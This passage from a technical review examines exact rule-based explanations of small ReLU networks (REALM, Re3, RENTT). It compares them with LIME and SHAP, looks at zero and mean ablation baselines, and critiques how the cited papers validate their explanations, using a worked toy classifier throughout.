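REALM clearly beats a single linear model, but its error on bike rentals is 59% higher than the teacher's. The student is almost as accurate as the teacher, so most of the loss comes from replacing the student's many local rules with 50 fitted ones. The image experiments used 10 regimes for MNIST, 10 for a set of flower photographs, and 20 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, REALM nearly matched the teacher, and its regimes grouped digits by writing style, such as slanted and upright 1s.

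REALM is approximate at each stage. Its patterns come from the student, so they don't show which of the teacher's neurons were on. One regime can contain many activation regions with different rules, and the regime's linear model is fitted mainly to the true labels rather than to those rules. The gate approximates the assignment to regimes, almost perfectly on forest cover but much less well on house prices, where there were 150 regimes.

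Similar patterns can also have very different rules. The patterns for inputs (2, 1) and (2, 1.4) differ only in g2, but x2 has a weight of 0 in one rule and −9 in the other. Grouping by rule therefore seems safer for explaining an existing small classifier. REALM is better suited to someone willing to replace the network with a simpler model.

### Regularisation

Barua and colleagues found that two common training penalties, one on the neurons' outputs (L1) and one on the size of the weights (L2), did not reliably reduce the number of regions. The penalties had little effect in shallow networks, while in deeper ones some settings lowered the count and others raised it. Some networks trained with the L2 penalty had more regions than those trained without any penalty.

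Smaller weights don't have to mean fewer regions, and a scaling argument based on the work of Hanin and Rolnick helps explain why. Suppose we multiply every weight by a positive number c and every bias in hidden layer k by c^k. Each pre-activation in layer k is then c^k times its old value, so every input keeps its pattern. With c = 0.1, every weight shrinks to a tenth of its size and no border moves. Barua and colleagues suggest penalising the variety of patterns, which would target the number of regions directly.

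### When patterns settle during training

Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of regions dips slightly and then recovers while a network trains on MNIST. But even when the number stays constant, borders can move past individual inputs and change their activation patterns.

In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) measured how much the weights changed at each training step and how much the activation patterns changed on a fixed set of validation inputs. They did this for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and the ReLU layers of transformers. Changes in the patterns subsided three times earlier than changes in the weights.

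Some gap is to be expected because, as Pérez-Corral and colleagues prove, a small enough change to the weights leaves an input's on/off pattern unchanged, except for exceptional weights and inputs. They trained without a learning-rate schedule, and one that shrinks the weight updates late in training might narrow the gap.

A table of patterns from late in training may still be accurate for the finished network, but its margin rules need recomputing. If one more training step raised the weight from g1 to class A from 1 to 1.1, the pattern at (2, 1) would stay the same, but the margin rule would change from 4·x1 − 5 to 4.2·x1 − 5.2, and the margin from 3 to 3.2.

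## Testing whether a trace explains the decision

A rule computed from the finished network can be exact and still be a poor explanation. Whether it is a good one depends on three separate questions, each with its own test:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the trace reproduce the output? | Put the input, and others with the same pattern, into the rule and compare the scores with an ordinary pass |
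| Does it identify what the decision depended on? | Change a feature or a neuron, predict the new margin from the trace, then run the network |
| Does it help a person? | Ask people with and without the trace to predict the network's answers or find its mistakes |

The first test only checks the code, as it did for OpenBox. A lookup table of the networks' predictions would match their test accuracy perfectly without containing any neurons. So Re3's perfect match doesn't show that its findings about neurons reflect how the networks decide, though Barua and colleagues take it as assurance that they do.

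An exact trace also reproduces the network's mistakes. In the RENTT experiments, the Iris network and its tree were both 77% accurate, so the tree explains the network's wrong answers as exactly as its right ones.

### Removing a neuron

Researchers usually remove, or ablate, a neuron by setting its output to zero and recomputing every later layer. At (2, 1), h1 contributes 2 to the margin of 3. If all the other switches stayed frozen, the margin without h1 would be 1 and the class would still be A. Recomputing the network gives a different answer:

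```
                         original    without h1
output of h1                 1            0
output of h2                 2            2
output of h3                 0            0
pre-activation of g1         2            1
pre-activation of g2        −1            1
margin                       3           −2
class                        A            B
```

The margin falls by 5 instead of the 2 that the trace predicts. The predicted 2 comes through g1, and the other 3 come from g2, which h1 no longer keeps at zero. If we remove h1 but hold g2 at zero, the margin is 1 and the class is A again.

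So g2 contributes nothing to the margin, but the network chose A partly because g2 was off. Removing g2 wouldn't show this, because its output is already zero. To test an inactive neuron, we have to switch it on, and we can take a realistic value from another input. The network assigns the input (2, 1.6) to class B, with outputs of 0.4 for h1 and 0.2 for h3. Copying only the h1 value into the pass at (2, 1) lowers the margin to 1.2, and copying only the h3 value lowers it to 2.2. Copying both lowers it to −0.2, which changes the decision to B. The decision at (2, 1) therefore also depended on h3 being off, which a list of active neurons would leave out.

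The frozen prediction is always right for a neuron in the last hidden layer, because no ReLU comes after it. For earlier neurons, it can fail when removing the neuron switches a later ReLU on or off. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* measured such failures on images in 2018. It set neurons to the values they have for an all-black image and compared the change in output with the neurons' contribution scores, which were computed from averaged gradients. The mean error was about 458 in the first convolutional layer and 256 in the second, in units of the network's scores. Averaging over 100 points instead of 10 left the errors almost unchanged, so coarse averaging was not the cause.

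Liu and colleagues object that interventions compare the original network with a modified one, so they don't explain what a neuron does in the unaltered network. The example supports this objection. Removing h1 changes the pattern at (2, 1) to (0,1,0 | 1,1), which no input produces in the unaltered network. When a real input leaves h1 and h3 both off, h2 can't exceed 1, but removing h1 leaves h2 at 2.

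The effect of removing a neuron also depends on which others have already been removed. Removing h1 lowers the margin by 5 if h2 is present and by 0 if h2 is already gone. Averaged over both orders of removal, the drop is 2.5 for h1 and 1.5 for h2. This reverses the ranking in the trace, where h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes 4. Liu and colleagues found that their route scores equal averages of this kind for a toy network that computes a + b − a·b. The two aren't equal for the neurons here, whose route scores from (0, 0) sum to 1 for h1 and 3 for h2.

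Removal is still useful. It shows how a changed network behaves, and it revealed the role of g2, which was not visible in the contributions. If a trace lists h1 as a minor reason for class A, it should at least include the fact that removing h1 changes the class.

### Zero or average

Zero may be a very unusual value for a particular neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Mean ablation instead sets the neuron to its average over a dataset. Resampling sets it to its value for another input, as in the test with (2, 1.6). *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the neuron's most common value.

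*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a neuron's output at any constant is the same as deleting the neuron and adjusting the biases of the next layer. The output of h1 averages 0.8 over the ten inputs in the table of patterns. Fixing it at 0.8 changes the bias of g1 from −1 to −0.2 and the bias of g2 from −1 to −2.6.

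The choice of constant changes the result for every active neuron at (2, 1):

| Neuron | Contribution | Margin with neuron at zero | Average output | Margin with neuron at average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | −2 (class B) | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| h2 | 4 | −1 (class B) | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| h3 | 0 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.72 |
| g1 | 4 | −1 (class B) | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| g2 | 0 | 3 | 0.12 | 2.64 |

All three active neurons look indispensable when their outputs are replaced with zeros, but none does when they are replaced with averages. Both results are correct because the two replacements test different things. The classifier needed some output from h1 to choose class A at (2, 1), but an average amount would have been enough. The average is also the more realistic test for h1, because the input (1.9, 1.1) produces exactly the first-layer outputs used in that test.

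Studies of larger networks disagree about whether zero or the average does less damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero significantly less damaging in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero too aggressive in transformers. A transformer's components all read from and write to one shared sum, so later components may depend on even an irrelevant component's usual output. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) preferred zero for reward models, which score the answers of language models, because averages gave more variable results. The 2018 study of cumulative ablation favoured zero for networks trained with dropout, but its results with L2 regularisation were mixed.

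These studies measure the change in performance over many inputs. For one decision in a small classifier, we can vary the neuron's output and watch the margin, so we don't need to choose a single constant. As we lower h1's output from 1, g2 switches on below 0.5 and the class changes below 0.25.

### Re3 compared with LIME and SHAP

You can also test a trace by comparing it with established explanation methods. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results around that input. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value relative to a baseline. Both need only the network's outputs and usually rely on random samples.

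Barua and colleagues averaged each feature's importance over the test set and compared the rankings from Re3, LIME and SHAP. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also ran each method with 50 random seeds on 15 test inputs and measured how well its rankings agreed from run to run. For the three-layer networks, the results were:

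| Dataset | Re3 and LIME | Re3 and SHAP | LIME across seeds | SHAP across seeds | Re3 across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.677 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| Wheat seeds | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.671 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Phone sensors | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.669 | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes survey | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Spambase | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.094 | 0.508 | 1.000 |

Four features have only 24 possible orders, so perfect agreement on Iris is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper's text also claims perfect agreement at every depth, but its table gives 0.80 for LIME with two hidden layers. On Spambase, which has 57 features, the rankings differ much more. A measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking was still 0.93 for LIME and 0.95 for SHAP, so most of the disagreement seems to be about less important words and characters.

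In the seed test on Spambase, LIME's top feature changed 648 times over 750 explanations, so a single LIME explanation of an e-mail would be hard to trust. Averaging over the test set probably removes much of this noise, which would explain why LIME agreed better with Re3 than with itself across seeds.

Re3 scores 1.000 because it contains no random step and always gives the same result for the same network and input. The score is no evidence that its attributions are right, since a program that listed the features alphabetically would also score 1.000. The test also doesn't show whether explanations would stay the same if someone retrained the network or changed the input slightly.

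Barua and colleagues also tested whether Re3's top five features had a higher average importance than its bottom five (the top two and bottom two for Iris). They chose both groups by importance, so the top group's average had to be higher. They still treat the significant differences as confirmation that Re3 separates important features from unimportant ones.

The Re3 paper says its aim was to show that Re3 gives results similar to those of LIME and SHAP, not to outdo them, and it counts this agreement as validation. The agreement makes a gross error in the code less likely, but as evidence about the network, it is only as good as LIME and SHAP are.

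### RENTT's tests with known answers

Monke and colleagues tested the common methods on functions whose correct explanations they considered known. They trained small networks to compute |x| and 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3. Both networks did so almost perfectly, with mean squared errors below one millionth.

The expected values follow RENTT-FI's definition of importance, in which a feature's effect is its local weight and its contribution is that weight times its value. For |x|, the effect should therefore be −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. For the linear function, the effects should be 4, 1 and 0.001. RENTT-FI returned these effects.

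On |x|, SHAP and BreakDown gave the right shape but were always 0.5 lower than RENTT-FI. BreakDown fixes the features one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. Both methods start from the average prediction, which was 0.5 here. At x = 0.8, they attribute 0.3 to x and 0.5 to that starting point, while RENTT-FI attributes all 0.8 to x. In either case, the values add up to the network's output. LIME did worse. Its curve had plateaus where the contribution should rise steadily, and the curve's shape depended on LIME's settings.

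For the linear function, Monke and colleagues also tested two methods that rank features over a whole dataset. Shapley Effects measures how sensitive the model is to each feature, and SAGE measures how much predictive power each feature adds. All methods put the three features in the same order, but the values were far apart:

| | x1 | x2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley Effects | 0.057 | 0.0034 | 17 |
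| SAGE | 0.054 | 0.0027 | 20 |

Shapley Effects divides up the variance of the output, and variance grows with the square of a weight. If x1 and x2 vary equally, the ratio should be 4² = 16, close to the 17 in the table. The method therefore seems to have divided the variance correctly, although the paper concludes that these methods misrepresent the features' relative importance.

The gaps were much larger on real datasets. The relative error between RENTT-FI and the three local methods, LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, ranged from 153% to 549% when the networks predicted numbers, and from 1,696% to 10,379% when they predicted classes. On the classification tasks, the three local methods differed from one another by at most 496%.

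Much of this gap may arise because the methods explain different quantities. RENTT's rule stops before the final activation, so it measures contributions to scores. If the other methods explained probabilities, their numbers would be far smaller. At (2, 1), for example, x1 contributes 8 to the margin but only 0.36 to the probability of A. The percentages are also relative to the average importance, which Monke and colleagues suspect is very low in classification tasks.

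Comparing rankings avoids the problem of units, but the rankings agree on only some datasets. The comparison used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for neither agreement nor disagreement. Between RENTT-FI and Shapley Effects, alpha was 0.98 for the diabetes classification data and 0.83 for Iris, but 0.005 for car evaluation and −0.41 for forest cover. So on Iris, the paper that supports the common methods and the paper that criticises them both found similar rankings. Where the rankings differ, part of the reason may be that the global version of RENTT-FI counts every region equally.

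They also ran a test that doesn't depend on any definition of importance, applying the common methods to each network and to its equivalent tree. A method that uses only a model's outputs should give the same explanation for both, apart from sampling noise. BreakDown's results typically differed by less than 5% on the regression tasks, but by more than 200% on Iris, wine quality and car evaluation. Some of this difference may arise because the tree and network aren't equivalent everywhere. RENTT builds branches only for patterns in its dataset, and these methods alter inputs, which can produce patterns that the tree lacks. Repeating the test with a complete tree would show how much of the difference comes from the methods.

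### What would decide between the two readings

Barua and colleagues treat agreement with LIME and SHAP as support for exact attributions, while Monke and colleagues treat disagreement as a fault in LIME and SHAP. Both readings assume that the methods measure the same thing. At (2, 1), three reasonable questions about the margin have three correct answers:

| Question | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| What does each feature's term add in the local rule? | 8 | 0 |
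| What explains the rise from (0, 0)? | 4 | 0 |
| What explains the difference from (2, 1.6)? | 0 | 3.8 |

The last two rows are exact Shapley values with different baselines. Explaining why the network chose A here but B at (2, 1.6) requires the last row, because the two inputs differ only in x2. The first row is exact but assigns zero to x2. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with their "ground truth" can favour whichever definition of importance one prefers.

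To find out whether a method is wrong, we should compare its output with the exact value of what it estimates. For SHAP on Iris, the four features have 16 combinations of actual and baseline values, so computing the exact Shapley values for one baseline takes 16 passes. If SHAP matches them, it disagrees with the trace because the two define a feature's contribution differently; otherwise, its approximation is inaccurate. For LIME, we can shrink the neighbourhood until it fits inside the activation region. At (2, 1), the radius must be below 0.316, and a correct linear fit to the margin must then return weights of 4 and 0. With a wider neighbourhood, LIME mixes the linear rules of several regions, and it may predict the effect of larger input changes better than the local rule does.

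The more useful method is then the one that better predicts how the margin responds to the input changes that matter to the user. One could test this by choosing realistic changes to each input in advance, using each method to predict the new margins, and comparing the errors. Neither paper reports such a test. The trace might predict better for small changes, and LIME or SHAP for large ones.

### Whether exactness is enough for a reader

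The argument for explanations that match the model exactly is that an inexact one can hide the flaw someone is looking for. Monke and colleagues describe their explanations as correct by design, because they come directly from the network's weights. But they accept that an explanation has to prove useful to people.

Woods and colleagues use two terms from human factors research to describe the conflict. "Likeliness" is the probability that an explanation accounts for what happened, and "loveliness" is how satisfying it is to the person receiving it. An exact account with thousands of steps may be likely but unsatisfying. They therefore aim for the shortest explanation that is still complete, but admit that even their reduced lists of inequalities may not satisfy users. Shortening an explanation further usually leaves out something true, and only a test with people can show which omissions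 do harm.

Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate their explanations with people, according to Suh and others (2025), cited by Monke and colleagues. No user study of exact ReLU traces or region inequalities seems to exist.

The closest evidence comes from *RuleMatrix* (2018), a tool that displays a classifier's behaviour as a grid of rules. Nine participants aged 22 to 30 used it to study a diabetes classifier with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They worked through 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average, and took longer on a task that required comparing several rules and features. One participant liked finding his own hypotheses in the rules and seeing how much data supported them.

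This suggests that people can work with short rules, but it is weak evidence that they can work with exact traces. The 20 rules only approximated the network, and each had at most three conditions. The exact rules that Nguyen and colleagues extracted from smaller networks were more than three times as long.

A direct study could split people into four groups, each shown either the local rule, the rule with its region's borders, a LIME explanation, or only the prediction. Everyone would predict the class of altered inputs, some of them across a border. For example, the rule traced at (2, 1) gives the wrong class at (2, 1.6), but someone who also has the borders could at least see that the rule no longer applies.
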